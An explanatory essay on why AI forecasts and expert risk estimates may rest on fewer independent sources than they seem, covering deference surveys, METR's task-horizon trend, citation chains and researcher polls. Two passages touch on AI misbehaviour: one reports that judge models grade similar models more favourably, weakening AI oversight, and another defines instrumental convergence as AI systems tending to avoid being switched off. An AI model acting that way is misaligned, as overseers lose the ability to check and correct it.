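If everyone moves the same fraction of the way to the average, the average stays where it is. The individual estimates typically end up closer to the truth, but the group hasn't learned anything new. The average improves if C, who was closest to the truth, moves a smaller fraction of the way than the others. Becker and colleagues found this pattern in their decentralised networks, where people with more accurate first estimates tended to revise them less.

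The most likely reason the Zurich students failed to improve is that those who knew more weren't much more stubborn than the rest. The experiment, with only twelve groups of twelve, may also have been too small to detect a modest improvement. The shape of the network doesn't explain the result, because none of the students had a central position either.

Whenever these forecasters talk to one another, their estimates move closer together, whether the average gets better, worse or stays the same. If AI forecasters' estimates converge, outsiders need to know whether new evidence has appeared or the forecasters have only been reading one another.

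### Whom AI forecasters said they followed

*Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports an October 2022 survey of 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss risks from AI. Respondents said whom they deferred to about AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. They could rank up to three people or sources, including themselves, by how much they deferred to each.

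Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy who had written a long forecast known as the biological anchors report. Each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named at least about twice as often as anyone below them. When the organisers gave more points to first choices than to second and third choices, the order changed slightly but the overall result did not.

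Counting names may overstate how many separate sources the respondents relied on. The organisers thought that some of the people named based their views on similar assumptions or arguments, so they also counted the answers in clusters. One cluster contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report, and another contained Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano might have been relying on one line of argument. A commenter suspected that some of the less popular choices also deferred to people in these clusters, which would make the true number of sources even smaller.

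The survey can't show how much AI researchers in general defer, or even how much typical users of the two websites do. Anyone could answer, and people who had thought about timelines for themselves may have been keener to take part. Many respondents named themselves, but some may have done so because, as one commenter suggested, it is "cool" to have a view of one's own. The organisers didn't ask how much weight respondents gave to each person.

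The ranking is also out of date, since the survey took place a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Christiano, one of the people named, is still influential, as Hinton's new timescale shows.

### Reporting an independent impression

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), the post that advertised the survey, asked people without views of their own to say whom they were deferring to, and how, instead of just giving a year. Its author suspected that people were treating one another's timelines as separate evidence when those timelines all came from perhaps ten people. This would make people too confident and lead groups of friends to settle on similar dates for no good reason.

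One commenter recalled a case from around 2018, when more than a dozen people told him that AI was about to pass some threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them so. He spoke to a couple of these trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. Hassabis may have had excellent evidence, but the dozen people repeating him added little to it.

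A fuller remedy is for forecasters to give two numbers. One is their overall view, which takes other people's opinions into account. The other is their independent impression, the view they would hold from the arguments and data alone.

Suppose Fay, Gus and Hana each study the evidence, and their independent impressions are that a milestone is 12, 24 and 24 years away. Fay speaks first and says 12. Gus averages her estimate with his own and says 18. Hana averages both of their estimates with her own and also says 18. Gus and Hana have each made a reasonable attempt to use what they heard, but someone who averages the three public estimates gets 16 years, while the average of the three impressions is 20. Fay's impression has two-thirds of the weight in the public average because she spoke first.

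Someone combining several forecasters' views should ask for their independent impressions, but someone who can ask only one forecaster should still ask for the overall view, which will usually be more accurate.

The name "independent impressions" is a little misleading, because these impressions are not necessarily independent judgements. The post's author explained in reply to a comment that people forming an impression can and should use other people's arguments if they find them convincing. If Fay, Gus and Hana all found the same report convincing, an error in it would affect all three impressions. Separating impressions from overall views corrects for copying, but not for shared data or arguments.

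It can also be hard to tell an argument from an opinion. One commenter said that when someone gives technical reasons for expecting AI in a certain number of years, listeners may think they are judging the reasons when they are trusting the speaker, who may not have mentioned the counterarguments. The commenter added that even people who try to keep their independent impressions separate from views based on deference find that the two "bleed into each other over time". The survey's organisers had the same difficulty, because respondents had to decide for themselves how much they must study a question before their view counts as independent.

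People can also influence one another by distrusting the same critics. Another commenter worried that people concerned about AI risk might dismiss sceptics such as Gary Marcus as a group, and might even become more confident that advanced AI is near because Marcus denies it. Someone who did this could sincerely say they deferred to nobody and still make the same error as the rest of the group.

These objections weaken the case for reporting impressions but don't defeat it. Suppose Gus and Hana can undo only half the influence that others had on them, and report impressions of 21 years instead of 24. The average of the three impressions is then 18, which is still closer to 20 than the public average of 16 is. The main danger is that readers will take "independent" literally and give such impressions too much weight, so it helps if forecasters also name the people and reports that influenced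 them most.

Forecasters can separate the two views more reliably if they write down an estimate before asking anyone else for theirs. That is easy with a new question, such as how a model will score on an unpublished test. It is much harder with the question of when human-level AI will arrive, because most people who study it had heard other people's dates before they came up with their own.

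## Tracing claims about AI back to their sources

Nobody has measured how strongly AI experts' errors correlate, but anyone can look up the experts' sources in four steps.

1. State the claim precisely and list the people and bodies that endorse it.
2. Follow each endorser's citations back to a primary source.
3. Count all the endorsers who end at the same primary source as one.
4. Check whether the remaining sources share methods, assumptions or people.

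Following citations backwards leads only to evidence that somebody cited. A reader also has to search for evidence that the endorsers left out.

### A belief about muscle disease

The neurologist Steven Greenberg traced a medical belief back to its sources. Inclusion body myositis is a muscle-wasting disease. Many researchers thought that patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had stated this. For *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Greenberg collected the 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the belief and mapped the 675 citations between them.

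He compared ten papers that reported relevant experiments. Four supported the belief, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of these came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 of them. The four supportive papers still received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments.

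Support for the belief then grew with hardly any new data. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of papers that each cite the next. If a new article cites three reviews, and each review cites four experiments, the article creates twelve paths to those experiments without adding a measurement. By October 2007 there were 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones. About 95% of all paths ran through four review papers from a single research group.

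Authors also changed the meaning of what they cited. One laboratory had found no β-amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and had found it in only a few fibres of the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation, and further citations of those papers created 7,848 supportive citation chains. Other authors stated as fact that β-amyloid appears before other signs of the disease, citing papers that had only suggested it. Of 37 citations for that claim, nine were to papers that didn't discuss the timing.

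After the third step, more than 200 endorsements trace back to one laboratory. The fourth step shows that the laboratory's papers share a weakness, because their chemical tests couldn't reliably tell β-amyloid from its precursor. Finding the six critical papers takes a separate search, and Greenberg found them because he had collected everything on the subject. When he simulated a literature in which critical papers were cited as readily as supportive ones, five of the six became authorities too.

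Greenberg ran no experiments, so his study doesn't show that the belief is false. He also picked a single belief to study, which leaves open how common such cases are.

### How METR measures the length of a task

One of the most quoted claims about AI is that the length of the tasks it can complete doubles about every four months. The measurements come mainly from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley with a staff of about 30. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* says AI researchers and Wall Street investors are obsessed with METR's chart.

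METR gives the same tasks to AI models and to skilled people, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the time a human expert needs for it, however long the AI takes. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

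P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the model has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task, but an 80% chance only on tasks of about 1.2 hours. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, were close to this.

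Few of the tasks are long enough to test the newest models properly. METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the two ends of that interval are about 15 months of progress apart.

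In March, METR (2026) explained that a penalty in its fitting procedure had mistakenly made every curve a little too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent values by up to 20% but hardly changed the trend. For example, if a horizon had doubled six times in two years, cutting its latest value by 20% would reduce that to about 5.7 doublings and lengthen the doubling time from 4 months to 4.2.

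The choice of tasks matters more. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the drop came from five tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of them, and METR took the result as a sign of how much a few tasks can matter. In a note from METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors complained that many people overstate its precision.

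The doubling time also depends on where the trend starts. In January METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the horizon would multiply by about 3.6, 7 and 17 in a year, respectively. "About four months" is closest to the 131-day estimate.

### Who else says four months

Three other bodies have published figures close to four months. The first is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024. According to a footnote, AISI calculated this from METR's data, using the horizons at which models succeed 80% of the time. Help Net Security then credited the number to METR in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Someone who read both pages could easily conclude that METR and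 AISI had each measured 4.2 months.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in its April 2026 update. It bases its forecasts on METR's horizons, which, according to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, it has called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Anthropic also relied on METR's horizons in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which put the doubling at "roughly every four months".

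| Who gives the figure | Doubling time | Whose test results |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | METR |
| AISI, software tasks | 4.2 months | METR |
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 4.5 months | METR |
| Anthropic | roughly 4 months | METR |
| AISI, cyber tasks | 4.7 months | AISI |

The first four rows therefore count as one source, but the three bodies that reused METR's results still add something. AISI did its own calculation at a different success rate, and a second calculation can expose mistakes like the one METR corrected in March. Anthropic can compare METR's trend with unpublished results and might not have repeated a number that those results contradicted. However, it also profits if people believe its models are improving fast. None of the three could have discovered that METR's tasks were unrepresentative, because they didn't test the models on other tasks.

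Critics often work from the same results. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's public data, concludes that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. It finds that correcting them changes forecasts by at most about a year, since the whole trend shifts by a similar factor. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes figures taken directly from METR.

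The same thing happened with another METR report in November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm, and quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, whose office is one floor above METR's. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

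All three were worried before the report came out, so it can't be the only source of their worry. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists Christiano and the AI Futures Project among those reconsidering their timelines in response to the report. He thinks they should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. The alarm would then have more than one source, but the others would be AI companies describing their own work.

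### Evidence that doesn't come from METR

AISI also estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 80% success, using its own cybersecurity tasks. This estimate is a second primary source because AISI chose different tasks and timed experts on over a third of them. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Three months earlier, however, AISI's estimate had been eight months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted.

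AISI and METR still share a good deal. Both measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, fit an exponential trend, and test models from the same few companies. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. METR also runs its tests on Inspect, software that AISI developed, although METR found little difference between Inspect and its own earlier software.

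A more important link between METR and AISI is that both use self-contained tasks with clear success criteria. Companies can train models on such tasks by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. If progress on these tasks is faster than progress on ordinary work, both organizations will overestimate general progress. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the two are worth about 1.3 independent sources by the effective-number formula. People who repeat METR's figure add practically no further evidence.

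The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research institute, offers a partial check. It combines scores from many benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on METR's tasks. The index can show whether progress has sped up, but it can't confirm a doubling time of four months because its scale isn't in hours. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures around the time companies released the first reasoning models in 2024. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify, which is the weakness METR and AISI share.

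Sceptics also use Epoch's index. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was close to the existing trend on a broader measure. His evidence was a graph that the technology writer Ramez Naam had drawn from Epoch's index, so Marcus, Naam and Epoch count as one source on this point.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam has since used data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. These data don't come from benchmarks, so they don't have the weakness that METR, AISI and Epoch share. But they depend on what the two companies chose to release, and a few months is a short period for estimating a trend.

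Naam's evidence and METR's can both be right if they concern different claims. METR and AISI support the claim that AI is quickly mastering longer tasks of a well-defined kind. Naam disputes the claim that it is mastering ordinary research work at the same speed. METR has begun to test the second claim itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports new results from METR's tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

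### The report behind earlier forecasts

Before METR's chart, many forecasters relied on Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when someone could afford it. Since no such AI existed, she based her estimates on biology.

Cotra based one estimate on a human lifetime. If the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a person learns for about 10⁹ seconds (32 years), the total is 10²⁴ operations. She based another on the computation evolution needed to produce the human brain, which she estimated at about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which assumed a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. After allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets, she arrived at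 a median date of about 2050.

Other forecasts started from this report. Holden Karnofsky used it in his essays on "the most important century", and Tom Davidson built on its framework in a 2023 model of how quickly AI might improve. Both worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, as did Joseph Carlsmith, whose study supplied the figure for the brain. If that figure were ten times too low, and the computation a developer could afford grew tenfold every four years, every forecast that used the figure would be about four years too early.

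The organisers of the 2022 deference survey placed Eliezer Yudkowsky in a separate cluster from Cotra and Karnofsky. He had argued in 2021 that the brain's computation is weak evidence of when researchers will find a method that works. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, so anyone who kept citing her for 2050 was endorsing a date she no longer held.

Many forecasters now extrapolate METR's time horizons instead. This is an improvement in one respect. Cotra's method depended on a comparison with the brain that nobody could check, whereas METR measures what existing systems can do, and forecasters can check the trend against new models every few months. But they still rely heavily on a single source, and they have to decide how long a horizon an AI would need before it could automate research, which METR's measurements don't settle.

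### Sixteen developers and a slowdown

METR is also the source of the popular sceptical claim that AI makes programmers slower. In July 2025 it published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial with 16 developers. They worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval about 2% to 39%).

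News outlets and critics of AI companies repeated the result widely, often as a statement about programmers in general. All of these accounts rely on the same 16 developers, and METR warned that they don't represent most developers. The tools have also changed since the study, in which the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour, compared with 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

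The trial is stronger evidence about how well developers judge the time AI saves them. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Averaging their opinions would not have removed this shared error. If other developers misjudge their speed in the same way, a survey of thousands may be little better as evidence than a survey of a few dozen.

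METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it on.

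The later evidence weakens the claim that AI slows programmers down, and it comes from METR, which also produced the original figure. A reader who distrusts METR's chart because METR made it has the same reason to distrust its slowdown finding. METR published both, which is evidence against the idea that it reports only alarming results.

### The 95% of companies with no return

Another sceptical figure is that 95% of companies' AI pilots produce no return. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The group interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. In August, *Fortune* reported that 95% of generative AI pilots were failing. Other outlets repeated the figure, and some linked it to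 a fall in technology shares that week.

The report contains more than one version of the claim. According to its summary, 95% of organisations get zero return from generative AI. Elsewhere, the figure concerns AI tools designed for a specific business task. About 60% of organisations had considered such tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into use. On those numbers, a quarter of pilots succeeded, which would make the failure rate among pilots 75%. For general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, the report's figures were 50% reaching a pilot and 40% in use, so four pilots in five succeeded.

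A company may also benefit without being able to measure it. The researchers looked for a measurable effect on performance or profit within about six months. If a tool saves each employee twenty minutes a day, the benefit may not appear in the accounts. But companies that spend heavily and can't find any benefit have reason to doubt the investment.

The sample is too small to give a precise rate. Five per cent of 52 organisations is two or three, and three successes in a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 16%. This sample wasn't random, since the researchers relied on organisations that agreed to talk and people who attended conferences. Project NANDA also develops technology for networks of AI agents, and the report recommends adaptive, agent-like tools as the way to succeed. That is a reason to check the method, though it doesn't make the figure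 wrong.

All the coverage provides no more evidence that 95% of pilots fail than the one small study behind it, which doesn't quite support the claim. The MIT name probably made the number more persuasive, but the university didn't check it separately. The interviews are reasonable evidence for the weaker claim that many companies struggled to profit from AI in early 2025.

### Asking several AI models

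Someone checking a claim may now ask several AI models about it and see whether they agree. Their agreement can be misleading, like agreement among experts who share sources, because companies train their models on much of the same text, with similar methods, and sometimes on the output of other companies' models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, and covered more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different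 designs.

Matching wrong answers don't prove that one model copied another, because a question may have one wrong option that tempts people as well as models. Whatever the cause, shared errors make the models' agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right.

Suppose five models answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, a unanimous answer is wrong about once in a thousand times. Suppose instead that all five get the same 10% of questions wrong and err independently on the rest, with each still right 80% of the time overall. A unanimous answer is then wrong about 17% of the time.

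Having one model grade another's answer doesn't help much either. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend has continued, choosing only the best models for a panel would make its agreement harder to interpret.

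Asking AI models for sources is more useful than asking them whether a claim is true. If five models all give four months as the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, they may have learned it from pages that quote METR, including pages that credit the figure to somebody else. If one of them cites AISI's cyber tasks, the reader has found a second source and can check it without trusting the model.

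## Who is counted in AI surveys, open letters and polls

In September 2026, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* presented nine AI experts who warn that the technology could soon kill everyone. The list is weak evidence about the risk, because an editor looking for nine such experts would have found them whether or not they are right. Suppose there are 20,000 AI researchers, and each would give this warning with a probability of 10% if the danger is real and 2% if it isn't. About 2,000 researchers would give it in the first case and 400 in the second. Either number is enough to fill the list, so the list's likelihood ratio is about 1. If nine independent researchers drawn at random had all given the warning, the ratio would be 5⁹, or nearly two million. A list of nine experts who call the danger overblown would also be weak evidence, because an editor could find those either way too.

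### Recruiting people who already share sources

Selection can also produce a group whose opinions depend on the same sources. People who share a community, employer or reading list have already met the same arguments and heard about the same incidents. In the earlier example, the average of a hundred forecasters with a shared error of 10 points and private errors of 20 points typically missed by just over 10 points. If the hundred came in equal numbers from ten communities, each with an unrelated shared error of 10 points, their average would typically miss by only about 3.7 points.

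The nonprofit Palisade Research used its own contacts to recruit current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a series of video interviews. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, and that Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. It acknowledges that the people who agreed to talk were mostly those with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show what worries the participants, but they are a poor way to find out how many of their colleagues agree.

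A self-selected audience can hold very different views from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people attending an event at Harvard University. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. When AI researchers answered nearly the same question in 2023, their median was 5%. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction risk are probably more worried than most.

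### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, tries to avoid this problem by writing to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues. It ran its first survey in 2016 and published its fourth, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The answers to the fourth survey date from December 2024, so they predate every system that made news in 2026.

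The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the fullest account of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of this question. Across all versions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

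The median doubled from 5% a year earlier, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People usually answer such questions with round numbers, so a small share of respondents moving from 5% to 10% can double the median without overall concern doubling.

With 1,489 answers, random sampling error on the 51% is only about 2.5 percentage points either way. The nine in ten who didn't reply are a bigger worry. If p is the share of all invited researchers who would say 10% or more, and such people are k times as likely to reply as the rest, then

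share among respondents = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Setting the left side to 51% gives the share among everyone AI Impacts invited.

| How likely worried researchers are to reply, compared with the rest | Share of all invited researchers who would say 10% or more |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Four times as likely | 21% |

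Critics raised the same concern about the 2023 survey. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one commenter estimated that AI Impacts had paid participants $138,000, and suggested instead offering $100 each to 4,000 randomly chosen people, in the hope that more of them would answer. Paul Christiano replied by asking how large the bias was likely to be.

Grace answered in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mostly concerns the 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. The largest difference in response rates she describes was for women, who took part at 66% of the base rate, a factor of about 1.5. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human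 machines, so the AI safety community can't have supplied more than about a tenth of the answers.

Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought about those impacts "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%, so committed activists probably didn't produce the result. But this also makes the result weaker evidence about the risk, since people who have thought little about a question probably aren't much more likely to give a high number if the danger is real than if it isn't. However, people who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts aren't highly reliable, and says it could do more about non-response, for example by paying some people much more than $50.

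The wording of a survey question can affect the answers, even if everyone responds. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave this a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked instead when all occupations could be fully automated, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second date should be 56 years later. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap either, though it thinks definitions and phrasing account for part of it. If both questions describe the same event, at least one date must be wrong by 28 years or more, however many people answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 69-year gap in the 2023 survey and warns that these surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

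In the smaller Cybernews survey of October 2026, 54 of 103 researchers (52.4%) said that human-level AI needs a breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even for a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about ten points, so the true share could easily be below half. In the same survey, 66% said that such AI already exists or will arrive within five years. At least 18% must have given both answers, so some of the researchers who think a breakthrough is necessary don't think human-level AI is far away.

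### How "half of researchers say 10%" spread

The best-known figure from these surveys comes from the 2022 round, which *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) presented as preliminary. In March 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. That month they repeated the figure in a *New York Times* essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, comparing the situation to boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it expect a 10% chance of a crash.

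The claim about half of AI researchers comes from a survey by AI Impacts, which contacted about 4,271 researchers and received 738 responses. In April 2023 Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and human cognition, checked the claim and pointed out that only 162 people had answered the question behind it. Half of that group is about 81 people.

AI Impacts replies that it gave each question to a random part of the sample, so a small number of answers doesn't mean people refused to answer. Random allocation protects against bias, and its only drawback is lower precision. With 162 answers, the margin of error is about eight points.

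Harris and Raskin's choice of question is harder to defend. In 2022, AI Impacts asked about outcomes like extinction in three ways, and the median answers were 5%, 5% and 10%. Harris and Raskin quoted the 10%, which was for humans being unable to control AI. That question is narrower than the one about any future AI advances, which had a median of 5%, so its median should have been lower. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the result shows how rough the numbers are. The respondents also had not necessarily helped build the leading AI systems. They were chosen because they had published conference papers, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented in the 2024 survey because those companies now publish less.

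Later reports introduced further errors. IFLScience called 5% the mean prediction in the 2023 survey, but 5% was the median and the mean was 16.2%. In September 2026, the summary at the top of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributed an estimate of more than 10% "this decade" to researchers at Anthropic. The article itself credits the estimate to one researcher, Evan Hubinger, who was talking about the next ten years.

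Geoffrey Hinton was then asked about the same figure over the same period. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC that 10% didn't seem unreasonable, and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that Hinton says there is a 10% chance. The article also gave a 10% figure from the 272-expert study by Saeri and colleagues, but that figure is for harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years.

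Half a dozen estimates of 10% would not by themselves show that experts have converged, because the estimates can be for different outcomes. Hubinger's 10% is for everyone dying within a decade, while AI Impacts' 10% has no deadline and includes disempowerment that people survive. Many people would also choose 10% for a risk they thought was serious but unlikely.

### Why groups give different numbers

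In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction separately from other catastrophes, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from AI Impacts.

| Group | Asked in | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.4% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
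| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| Published AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, at any time | 10% |

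The same AI experts gave 3% for extinction and 12% for the lesser catastrophe, so a fourfold difference between two surveys may come entirely from how they define the outcome. The difference between experts and superforecasters is a real disagreement, because both groups answered the same questions and then spent months trying to persuade each other. The medians don't show whether the experts are too worried or the superforecasters aren't worried enough.

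A question's format can matter more than its definition. AI Impacts cites an experiment from the tournament's report in which people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that the format would have this effect on its own respondents, because many gave answers well above 5%, which are hard to explain as clumsy attempts to express a tiny number.

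People who lead AI safety work gave higher estimates, with a median of 25% in a February 2026 survey of 59 of them. This is to be expected, since few people would build a career on preventing a catastrophe they thought almost impossible. But people who think AI is likely to end in disaster are also less likely to work on building it, so researchers who publish AI papers are a selected group too. Suppose students' estimates of the risk are spread evenly between 0 and 30%, and everyone above 15% goes into safety while everyone below goes into building AI. The safety researchers will have a median of 22.5% and the builders 7.5%, before either group has learned anything from its work.

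Knowledge of the arguments varies in the same way. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The experts who worried least were the least familiar with such ideas.

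People who know the arguments may be more worried because the arguments are good and persuade those who hear them, or because worried people look for the arguments. Most people who can explain the astrological houses believe in astrology, just as most people who can explain how vaccines work believe in vaccines, so the correlation alone doesn't show whether the arguments are good. A better test would give the arguments and the best objections to a random half of a group of experts, then compare the two halves' views, although people can still find a bad argument convincing.

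Experts' views also vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the university researchers were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers may have seen better evidence, or may have absorbed their colleagues' expectations. Which explanation is right affects what would change their minds, but 25 interviews are too few to tell.

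A forecasting record can sometimes show which group was wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If 300 experts were right on average and made unrelated errors, the error of their median would typically be about 7% of a single expert's error. A large error in the median therefore suggests that the experts shared errors despite their different professions.

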